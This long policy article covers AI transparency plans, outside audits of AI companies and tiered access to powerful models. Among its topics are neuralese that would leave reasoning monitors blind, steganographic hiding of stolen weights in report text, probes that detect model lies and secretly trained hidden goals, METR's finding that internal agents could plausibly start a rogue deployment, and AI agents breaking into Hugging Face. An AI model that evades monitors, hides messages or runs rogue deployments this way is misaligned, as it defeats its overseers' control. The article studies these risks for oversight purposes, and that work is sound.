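- **Lower risk** covers everything else, including chatbots and most office work. Companies may run these services without storing users' data, but only models behind the frontier qualify for the full version of this privacy.

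Guards carry the high-risk logs, and some of the others, to the research data centres so that safety researchers can study them.

Plan A offers little privacy protection. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critical essay, points out that both governments would have physical access to unencrypted AI traffic, and that the plan caps fully private inference at the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips worldwide. The cap for inference without such privacy is 100 billion, a million times larger. The plan also bans new advanced open-weight models, so people could not avoid monitoring by running a frontier model at home. One of the plan's authors replied that surveillance would probably be worse under most alternatives, and that the plan would still work without the ban and with far more private inference.

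### How long it would take to steal a model

Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each takes up two bytes. The file is then 2 terabytes, or 2 million megabytes. Copying it out of the data centre at 1 megabyte per second would take 2 million seconds, or a little over 23 days, and the thief would need the entire channel for all of that time.

Buying the whole channel for three weeks would be expensive and very conspicuous. Hiding the file in 1 per cent of the traffic would take a thief more than six years, and using a tenth of a per cent would take more than sixty. Astral Codex Ten's estimate that copying a model out over the network would take decades is right if the thief can use only a very small share of the channel, or if the file is much larger. A thief could also compress the weights to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality, and take them out through the full channel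 in under six days.

The cap therefore gives other defences time to work, but it can't stop a theft that nobody notices. This is one reason to copy all outgoing traffic to a free public database, where anyone can search it for disguised data and investigators can return to it years later. Because the database is public, a rich bidder who buys space on the channel gets no private information.

Public inspection can miss stolen data, because a thief can hide it in innocent material, for example by encoding a few bits in the word choices of an ordinary report. If nobody spots the code, the public database helps the thief, since an accomplice anywhere can download the report without bidding for it.

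The cap also leaves other routes open. New models must be sent from the research data centres to the inference data centres, and that link must be fast because the files are large. People who go in and out could carry storage devices, so guards search them. Customers constantly receive model outputs, which a competitor could use for distillation.

### Better rules and more safety researchers

Officials who regulate frontier AI need technical advice, but most people who know the newest models work for the companies that built them. Kokotajlo and his co-authors argue that public research would end regulators' dependence on these companies for advice. Academics and rival companies could compare a company's safety case with its actual code and experiments. Courts could judge whether a regulator had punished a company for good reason or out of political bias.

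METR's experience shows how poorly the present arrangement works. According to Planned Obsolescence, when METR prepared its Frontier Risk Report on several leading companies, its questions had to have an obvious link to the risk of misaligned AI, so it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they had shared. For months only a small group inside METR could discuss the material, and when more people saw it, they raised many points the group had not considered. A friend of the author compared the process to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owner about unlocked doors.

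This is strong evidence that evaluators need more freedom to explore, but weaker evidence that everyone does, since METR could have asked better questions if the companies had given its staff full access.

Publishing everything could also discourage companies from looking for flaws in their models, a problem the plan calls "safety theater". A company that tests whether its model lies to users would have to reveal the results immediately, so it might run only tests that it expects the model to pass. The public market in research compute would partly remedy this, because a university could pay to run the test that the company avoided. Regulators could also make certain tests compulsory.

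Regulators with good evidence may still make poor decisions. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a new training dataset. In this scenario, academics warn a 200-person American agency that the company's model seems to have become smarter, but the agency is also dealing with complaints about biased European models and an ocean data centre that harms fish. Other companies copy the technique before the agency reaches a view. The commenter doubted that this kind of regulation could slow progress more than twofold, and trusted governments more to control physical objects such as chips and chipmaking machines.

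Total transparency would probably do the most to increase the number of people working on safety. In 2026, only a small share of the people qualified to do safety research have access to the latest models and evidence. Under the plan, an academic could buy compute and study the same half-trained model as the company's staff, although a large company could still afford far more experiments.

If AI research were public, companies would have less reason to pay for safety research themselves. If one company spent $50 million on a better way to detect deception, its competitors could use the method the next day for free. Kokotajlo and his co-authors propose large public subsidies for this work. Another idea is a patent that would temporarily let the inventor of a safety technique deploy more capable models than its rivals. Subsidies seem safer, because the patent would reward safety work with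 permission to take more risk. In both cases, officials would have to decide which research improves safety, and companies would have an incentive to relabel their ordinary work as safety research.

### Would publication slow the race?

A company that discovers a better algorithm can currently keep it secret and gain a lead. If rivals could copy every discovery immediately, companies would gain less from racing to make one. Kokotajlo et al. give the example of "neuralese", in which a model reasons in internal numbers that people cannot read. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety monitors read this text for signs of trouble. Many researchers would be sorry to lose this written reasoning, but each company has a reason to explore neuralese in case a rival does so first. If all research were public, a company could see that nobody else was trying and would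 gain little by going first.

Critics reply that companies would still benefit from going first. Even after the research is published, a rival needs time to train its own model, and the first company can win customers in the meantime. Publication also rewards many researchers, who want credit for their ideas. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, accepted this point on a podcast. According to a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, he said that regulation must be the main way to slow algorithmic progress.

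Publication might even speed up progress. Google researchers published the transformer, the design OpenAI and Anthropic built their success on. Another commenter argued that most advances in AI have come from such sharing. He would let only security-cleared researchers see advanced work and make passing it on a serious crime. Kokotajlo replied that such limits on speech would make it harder for the public to assess AI risks and safety cases.

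The plan relies on regulators to hold back new algorithms and gets most of its progress from extra compute, which inspectors can count and guard. Companies would invest less in algorithms they cannot keep to themselves, which on this view is an advantage. Lower investment would also leave fewer new discoveries to leak to covert projects.

This approach fails if someone discovers a method that makes dangerous AI possible on modest hardware. The plan would have helped make public the steps that led to the discovery, and governments could not withdraw them. A smaller advance could also make existing open-weight models more dangerous, and a ban on new ones would not remove the copies people have already downloaded. One commenter, who thinks a breakthrough on small machines is unlikely, estimated that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. The case for total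 transparency depends on that estimate being roughly right, because control of data centres could then contain most of what the plan reveals.

### Catching cheats and hidden loyalties

Public records would make it riskier to break the agreement. A company planning an illegal training run might learn how a small team of government auditors works and disguise the run accordingly, but it could not predict what thousands of strangers would look for in its logs.

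Regulators could also write simpler rules if AI research were public. Many AI companies have said they will not put too much training pressure on their models' written reasoning, because that pressure could teach a model to hide its intentions. "Too much" is hard to define in a law. Planned Obsolescence argues that total transparency would make a perfect definition unnecessary, because researchers at competing companies would see violations of the commitment's spirit and object right away.

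The narrow channel limits how much the public can check. At 1 megabyte per second, it can carry about 86 gigabytes a day. If 10,000 AI agents each wrote 50 words of reasoning per second, at roughly six bytes per word, they would produce three times as much text as the channel could carry, even without code or test results. Outsiders would therefore rely on samples and on summaries written by an AI inside the data centre. They would have to trust this AI to search honestly, even though the purpose of the search is to find out whether AI is trustworthy. On-site auditors, who can read the internal database directly, would remain essential. The logs would also not cover any chips that inspectors had failed to find.

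Transparency could also expose hidden loyalties. A developer might secretly train a model to favour the company or its chief executive, and then sell it to an army or a ministry. Under the plan, American and Chinese monitors publicly record each step in the training of every frontier model, so neither government could hide such a loyalty without the other's help.

Whether that record is enough depends on what an auditor needs most. The Open Source Initiative argues that the training process is important. Without the training code or copies of the model saved during training, auditors cannot reproduce its development and will find it harder to learn when and where a bias entered. In a paper on the safety of open-weight models, Casper and colleagues note that publishing weights carries risks but allows more open research and testing. *Auditing AI*, a policy article, cautions that training data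 alone cannot show for certain whether a system has a particular property. Auditors must therefore test the model as well as read about how the company made it.

Under the plan, auditors can read all the code and run experiments on the weights without seeing or copying them. The weak point is the opaque database, because it contains some of the training data. A developer could plant a secret loyalty in the model with a small set of training examples that no outsider can read, while the code looks normal. Tests might miss the loyalty if it affects the model's behaviour only in rare circumstances, such as a coup. Researchers who look for hidden goals inside the network need its activations, which are also in the opaque database. They would have to run their analysis inside the data centre and take away only the results.

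### Disputes over what to ban

With transparency, the American and Chinese governments can both see that a company is doing something dangerous, but they still have to agree on what to do about it. In the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 in continual learning, which would let a model pick up new skills after its release. The economic value would be huge, but safety cases then depend on testing a model before people use it. Chinese regulators consider the work acceptable, and American regulators want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and after they bargain, threaten and yell at each other, Xi agrees to a ban in both countries. In general, practices become forbidden everywhere when a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", considers them unsafe.

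*Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is only half an agreement. Treaties normally limit threats by setting out how the parties will settle disputes, as the World Trade Organization's rules were meant to do. Plan A details how the two countries could destroy each other's data centres but gives no procedure for resolving a disagreement before it gets that far. A government might refuse to sign on those terms. If it did sign, there is no reason to expect the side with more bargaining power to make the wiser decision.

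One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. Even without one, he argued, research transparency and mutual deterrence would significantly improve on the status quo, with governments handling each case as it came up. The group also answered the policy writer Séb Krier, who had complained that a "cadre of elites" would decide which research to permit. According to *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, American and Chinese regulators would coordinate bans on egregiously dangerous research, but the plan creates no central planner, and the evidence behind each ban would be public.

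Public evidence would make it harder for either side to invent a danger, but it would not settle honest disagreements. The critic noted that radar can show nuclear missiles in the air, while governments would have no such clear signal for AI and would have to rely on experts, who often disagree about whether a technique is dangerous. Each side would therefore suspect the other of using safety as a pretext to damage its economy. The critic also doubted that the missing procedure was an oversight. With only two members, the agreement has no way to break a tie, and neither the United States nor China is likely to give other countries the deciding vote.

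## Showing sensitive information only to auditors and cleared staff

Total research transparency would let anyone check a company's work, but also copy much of it. Under other designs, a small group of outsiders sees the sensitive material and reports its conclusions to everyone else. In a financial audit, for example, an accountant examines the company's ledgers, and shareholders read the accountant's opinion without seeing the ledgers themselves.

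AI auditors, also called evaluators, are mostly government testing institutes, small research groups such as METR and, more recently, consultancies. In the United States they have no general right of access, so they negotiate with each company over what they may examine and publish.

### What auditors learn from models and records

In the simplest audit, the auditor has black-box access, sending requests to the model and reading the answers as a customer would. This is enough to show whether a model will write working malware or rates two groups of job applicants differently. It reveals much less about why the model gave an answer, or whether it would behave the same way outside a test. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that models are becoming able to recognise evaluations. Companies have reason to be wary of granting even this much access,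 because outsiders have used APIs to work out characteristics of a model, extract its training data and distil it.

With white-box access, the auditor can also look inside the model. As the model processes a request, each layer of the network passes a set of numbers, called activations, to the next. These activations sometimes show signs of deception that the answer does not. Access to the weights and training data can reveal more. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in which teams looked for a goal that researchers had secretly trained into a model. A team with the weights and training data found the goal, but the team with only API access did not.

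Company records cover matters that testing the model cannot settle, such as how many copies staff run internally, what those copies are allowed to do and who checks their work. In early 2026 METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's risk report on catastrophic risk from models as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the evidence included five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each conclusion that relied on non-public evidence, so readers could see which ones they had to take on trust. METR (2026) also published its original and updated reviews side by side, with an appendix on the differences.

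An auditor who relies on records sees only what the company wrote down and agreed to hand over. If the auditor can also test the model, they can compare the records with the test results.

### How much access, data and compute an audit needs

Auditors usually ask for deeper access, and companies usually resist. Goyal and colleagues studied this dispute experimentally, measuring how well an audit works as the auditor gets more access to the model, more data (measured by the number of queries) and more compute.

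The auditor in these experiments was a probe, a small neural network trained to make one judgement about another model. The researchers varied the probe's access in steps. At the lowest step, it received only the model's answer. Next it received the model's confidence, and then the model's layers, starting with the one closest to the output. The researchers varied compute by changing the size of the probe, and ran the experiment 64 times for every combination of access, data and compute.

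One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes. For probes of at least moderate size, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, so an auditor with enough outputs can measure it directly.

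Access mattered far more when the developer was cheating. In this task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. A probe given only the model's yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing, however many queries it had. It did better when given more of the model's internals, including the layer closest to the input. A developer can easily swap a "yes" for a "no" but would find it harder to fake all the internal numbers that should have led to the answer.

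The last task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers scored each probe by the chance that it rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

| What the probe had | Average score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no internal layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.92 |
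| 3,000 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.98 |

Thirty times as much data therefore almost made up for having no access to the model's internals. Nearly all the benefit of access came from the layer closest to the output, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. Knowing this trade-off could help in negotiations, since a company that refuses to give access to its model's internals could offer the auditor many more queries instead.

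The probes' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not seen in training, even with full access and the most data. In one of these new settings, a model falsely denied knowing the answer to a question from a user who had stated a harmful purpose. Extra data often lowered the scores on new lies, and extra access sometimes did too, perhaps because the probes had learned the quirks of the lies they trained on. An auditor of a frontier model faces a similar problem, because there are no labelled examples of a kind of deception that has not yet been discovered.

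The results support matching an auditor's access to the question the auditor needs to answer, but they are a weak basis for setting any particular level of access in law. The models in the first two tasks were tiny, and the lies came from a benchmark in which researchers had mostly instructed the models to deceive. The benefit of full access also varied, raising the score by 0.21 for one language model and by 0.08 for another. The experiments did not test access to training data, internal documents or logs, which might matter most after an accident.

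### How METR made its Frontier Risk Report

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in the first half of 2026, was based on much deeper access than outside evaluators usually get. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its staff used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and received non-public information, including information about how the companies themselves used those models. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. Nobody could have reached that conclusion by testing public products, because the conclusion depends on unreleased models and on how companies supervise them.

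Ajeya Cotra, the METR researcher who ran the process, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that METR had to work from a questionnaire that covered only misalignment risk. She added that only a small group of METR staff could discuss the companies' answers until the companies had finished redacting them.

The questionnaire worked best for dangers that METR already knew about. For example, METR asked whether any model reasoned in neuralese, and all four companies stated that none did. That answer is useful, and a company would take a serious risk by lying about it. But METR could not ask about a danger it had not thought of, and there was no room for the open-ended questions that might have revealed one.

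Secrecy also kept evaluators from discussing their work with colleagues. In METR's first embedded exercise, an evaluator worked inside a company to look for weaknesses in its defences, and he was the only METR employee allowed to know the details. For three weeks he kept a straight face in meetings with his manager so as not to reveal how the exercise was going. Nobody else at METR could check his work by debating it with him, as colleagues normally would.

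Cotra concluded that total research transparency would make writing and enforcing rules far simpler. She does not expect it, because governments would have to force very powerful companies to give up valuable secrets, and the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China. She thinks a more limited system of outside auditing is likely and could achieve a lot, especially if evaluators work inside companies. But she warns that anything less than total transparency would make it harder to know whether people can trust AI systems that may soon have great power over them. Cotra's employer, METR, would benefit from wider access for auditors. Her account of the report's shortcomings is still credible, because METR has no interest in making its own best-known work look weaker.

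### Who chooses the auditor and edits the report

Access terms can be much tighter after an accident, when the company has more to lose. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, METR carried out the only outside investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could address only seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

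That September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, said they would welcome embedded evaluators. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton responded by setting conditions for such arrangements. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence".

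The companies were less generous in private. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) cited two people familiar with the negotiations who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

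*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises the milder accounts that Anthropic and OpenAI gave Reuters. Anthropic said that its established evaluators choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that firms new to its models must for now submit their reports for its approval. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports. It said that it normally cuts confidential details and that evaluators may tell readers when the cuts are large. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

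Redaction is hard to judge when a trade secret is also evidence of risk. Suppose a company finds a way to train models that reason without writing anything down. The method may be worth billions, but it would also leave monitors that read a model's written reasoning with nothing to read. A report that left it out would protect the company's property but mislead readers about safety. Letting evaluators say publicly when a report has large cuts helps, because readers then know something is missing. It would help more if a regulator also received the full version and could judge whether each cut was justified.

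How evaluators are chosen and paid creates further conflicts of interest. The companies choose their evaluators, and Anthropic is paying the first one it has embedded, Faculty, which is part of the consultancy Accenture. METR says companies have given it access to models and tokens, the units of text used to measure and bill for model use. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* points out that private companies control most of the data and computing power that audits require, so an evaluator may be unable to work without such help.

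Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators without commercial ties for their close links to effective altruism, a movement whose members have funded and staffed much of the work on AI catastrophe. One possible remedy is to require every evaluator to meet a common standard. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have discussed creating a standards body, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. If they did, the companies under audit would be writing the rules for their auditors.

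### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who can tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

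The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have a legitimate rule against sharing certain material, and a researcher can break it while trying to give an evaluator an honest picture. Outsiders can't judge the case without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorised them to share. Such disputes would be less likely if each audit had written terms stating which employees may discuss which subjects with the evaluator. SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR, so they would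 not clearly settle such a dispute.

### The White House Accord and California's AB 1

Two plans would make outside audits routine, one through voluntary commitments and the other through state law.

On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before they have a common standard to audit against. The companies will also hire their own auditors, which leaves the conflict of interest in place.

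Government evaluators don't depend on the companies for money, but they may depend on politicians. CAISSI, the main American testing body, is an independent division of the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. Government testing can also be optional. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British institute.

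California's AB 1, introduced on 7 December 2026, would give the state a much larger role. Illinois's law lets each company hire its own auditor, but under AB 1 the state would assign embedded evaluators to large developers. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) summarises her bill's other main changes to SB 53:

- Developers would have to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, as well as before release.
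- They would have 24 hours to report a critical safety incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk, and the definition would cover incidents like those of summer 2026.
- The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or to disclose information about it.
- The strictest duties would apply to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, whatever their revenue.

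Mowshowitz adds that the bill lowers the compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, the same as the European Union's. It also treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI, as a catastrophic risk. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, is a co-sponsor.

State assignment would stop companies from picking lenient evaluators, and the duty to assess models before internal use would fill one of the largest gaps in SB 53. The plan still needs enough qualified evaluators, and officials who can tell good ones from bad. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that lawmakers are still learning about the job and its pitfalls. Congress could also block the bill. A draft of the Great American AI Act would override state laws on model development for three years, and Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills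 as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that the draft could conflict with some of California's proposals.

### Filtered transparency and algorithmic security

Embedded evaluators and the researchers they watch go home at night. Two stricter designs put researchers, auditors and computers behind the same physical boundary and control what comes out. The AI Futures Project considered both for Plan A before recommending total research transparency.

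Under filtered transparency, American and Chinese auditors inside the boundary can see enough to verify the agreement and judge whether the research is safe. They write reports on topics such as current capabilities and the safety of new model designs. Researchers can come and go, but both sides must approve a report before it leaves. The public may see a redacted version.

Algorithmic security is meant to keep research methods from leaking. Researchers and auditors live on site and cannot leave or send messages. In one version, the outside world receives only an occasional one-bit signal, which could indicate, for example, whether the rules are being followed.

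| What crosses the boundary | Filtered transparency | Algorithmic security |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | To inference data centres only | To inference data centres only |
| Auditors' reports | Yes, after approval and redaction | No, or at most a one-bit signal |
| Researchers and auditors | Can enter and leave | Must stay inside |

Both designs let customers keep using frontier models, since finished weights still move to the data centres that serve the public.

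Filtered transparency relies on a fairly small group to find every mistaken assumption in a safety case. The AI Futures Project describes how this could fail. American companies might all train the same political bias into their models. American auditors might be too busy to notice or might share the bias, and Chinese auditors might notice but not care. Secrecy would also restore a company's incentive to explore neuralese, because rivals could no longer copy the result immediately. A company that had invested in neuralese would then have a reason to persuade auditors that it was safer than it seemed.

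Algorithmic security requires even more trust in the auditors. If the auditors inside make a mistake, or come to sympathise with the researchers they live with, nobody outside has the evidence to correct them. Outsiders who receive a reassuring signal cannot tell how careful the auditors were.

### Why methods are harder to protect than weights

Security specialists grade the protection of model weights by the strongest attacker it is likely to stop. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in the RAND Corporation's *Securing AI Model Weights*, define five security levels:

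1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers looking for easy targets.
3. Criminal syndicates and company insiders.
4. Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies.
5. The most capable states' highest-priority operations.

Plan A aims for the highest security level, often written SL5. That is very difficult, but the files are so large that limits on transfer speed and searches for storage devices are effective.

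None of these measures can stop people from leaving with what they remember. A researcher can explain a better way to train a model in a few sentences. Even people who aren't spies can pass on information when they change jobs or talk to friends, and knowing which approaches failed can save a rival months of work. OpenAI and Anthropic had the same worry when they discussed keeping evaluators from working at two companies at once.

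Some advances are harder for people with access to take with them. If progress comes from a huge, carefully prepared set of training data, knowing that the data exists is much less useful than having a copy. Code falls in between, since an expert may remember the important part and rewrite the rest.

The AI Futures Project considers SL5 protection for algorithmic secrets "incredibly difficult". It thinks total research transparency would not provide this protection, filtered transparency would provide part of it, and algorithmic security might succeed. Plan A therefore relies mainly on discovering fewer new algorithms.

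### How much would leak

One of the plan's authors has estimated how much AI progress covert projects could obtain under each design. The estimate assumes that half of progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute. A project that steals a model's weights gets the benefit of the compute that went into them, so the calculation is:

leaked progress = ½ × share of algorithms leaked + ½ × share of weights leaked

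For total research transparency, this gives half of 67 per cent plus half of 10 per cent, or about 38 per cent. The author also estimated how much safety-relevant information would reach the wider world, weighting it by its importance for decisions.

| Design | Algorithms leaked | Weights leaked | Total progress leaked | Safety-relevant information reaching outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | about 38% | 90% |
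| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | about 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | about 7% | 0% |

The 67, 47 and 14 per cent figures are leak rates, according to the project's own explanation, but one published table mislabels them as the share of algorithmic progress "defended". If that label were right, publishing everything would protect algorithms best, and the totals would be about 22, 27 and 43 per cent.

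On these numbers, moving from total to filtered transparency would reduce leakage by about 14 percentage points and the safety-relevant information available to outsiders by 50 points. Moving from there to algorithmic security would reduce leakage by another 17 points and remove the remaining 40 points of information. Whether either step is worthwhile depends on which danger seems greater. Someone who mainly fears a secret project would accept the loss of information. The AI Futures Project fears bad regulation more, so it prefers to publish.

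All the inputs are guesses. The authors call the algorithm figures very rough, say they are not security experts, and invite people who are to make their own forecasts. The totals also depend heavily on the assumption that progress is split equally between algorithms and compute. If algorithms and data accounted for 80 per cent of progress, the totals would rise to about 56, 38 and 11 per cent, and secrecy would look more valuable.

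The estimate for filtered transparency also covers a wide range of designs, which differ in how much the censors remove. The project expects most algorithms to leak through people leaving the site. If that is right, more detailed public reports could give outsiders much more information about safety while adding fairly little to the leaks. The reports would still need careful checks, because a thief could hide pieces of a model's weights in the text.

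### When publication could do harm

Most of the information auditors handle is sensitive because it is commercially valuable or could help a rival project, but some could cause harm more directly if published. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports that each company separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies made the discoveries while testing unreleased models and told the American government first. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods.

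The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both have brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use. The public therefore has confirmation from a body that did not make the discovery, without the details an attacker would need.

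*The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) traces computer security's distrust of secrecy to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy knew how it worked. Hiding a flaw does not remove it, and others may find it. But the paper also explains why researchers rarely publish a new attack immediately. In coordinated disclosure, they tell the developer privately, allow time for a fix and then publish, so that everyone can learn from the mistake.

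A weakness in a widely used cryptographic method is much harder to fix than one in a single program, because banks, governments and device makers must each replace the method, and some will take years. Publishing the weakness immediately would give attackers that time to exploit it. Under total research transparency, anyone could have requested the models' written reasoning about it, unless the rules made an exception for such discoveries. Any version of that proposal needs a way to withhold dangerous results, and therefore needs someone with the authority to decide which ones are dangerous.

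Partial disclosure also has drawbacks. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, and people had to guess which systems were at risk. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, was not broken, but organisations still don't know which of their systems to replace first. They can follow the general advice to adopt the newer standards, which reveals nothing sensitive. Auditors of AI models will often find it harder to give a useful warning without revealing how the model works.

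Secrecy may not last long. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third could do the same. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Secrecy is useful only if the organisations that rely on the weak algorithms replace them before someone else finds the flaws.

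## How companies decide who may use their strongest models

Anthropic and OpenAI sell their general-purpose models to almost anyone, but they reserve some abilities, mainly advanced hacking skills, for customers they have checked. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (2024) uses "access regime" to mean the full set of permissions a company grants. For example, a government institute might inspect a model's weights, while trusted researchers fine-tune it through an API and the public only chats with it.

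In Kembery and colleagues' scheme, the tiers that Anthropic and OpenAI set up in 2026 differ mostly in who gets access and what those users may do, and much less in which parts of the model they can reach. A higher tier mainly changes which requests the company's software blocks, and even the most trusted bank never receives the model's weights.

### From application to withdrawal

A system for controlling who may use a company's strongest models needs three technical components, according to *Asymmetry by Design* (2025): identity checks, controls on what the model will do, and monitoring. All three appear in the published rules of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals do work that the company's general models refuse.

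Suppose a twelve-person firm tests hospital networks by trying to break into them. An administrator applies for the whole firm, proves their identity and gives the firm's legal name, address and registration number. The firm also sends evidence of its work, such as a testing accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a software flaw. A small firm with neither can offer a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a redacted report or client reference. It must also attest that it runs background checks and controls the devices its staff use.

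The firm needs a second approval because it works for clients. Its staff may then use Claude on a hospital's behalf, but may give the hospital only finished work that they have reviewed. Approval takes effect only after the administrator switches it on for a particular workspace and adds the testers named in the application.

The testers can now ask for working attack code, but Anthropic still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage in every tier. It normally keeps the firm's data so that it can look for misuse. If it sees a violation, it can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion". A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, ideally with better evidence, but the rules offer no appeal to anyone outside Anthropic.

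### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's first restricted release of 2026 was Claude Mythos Preview. In April the company gave the model to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. There was no open application process. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, some of them in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected less careful developers to have similar models soon, and wanted defenders to prepare before then.

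By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations. It later offered $35 million in credits for open-source security (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). Yet in October Anthropic (2026) conceded that the project had not reduced cyber risk enough. The number of flaws found is a poor measure of what the head start achieved, because a flaw stays dangerous until users install a fix.

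The restriction failed on the day Anthropic announced the model, when members of a private online forum gained access to it, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group used leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess the model's location. They reportedly used it regularly but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic had vetted its partner organisations carefully, but this did not protect against someone gaining access through a supplier.

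### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but at first only Glasswing partners could use Claude Mythos 5, which had the safeguards against hacking removed.

Fable's safeguards rely on classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt at distillation, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. It also admitted that it had made the classifiers stricter than ideal to release the model sooner.

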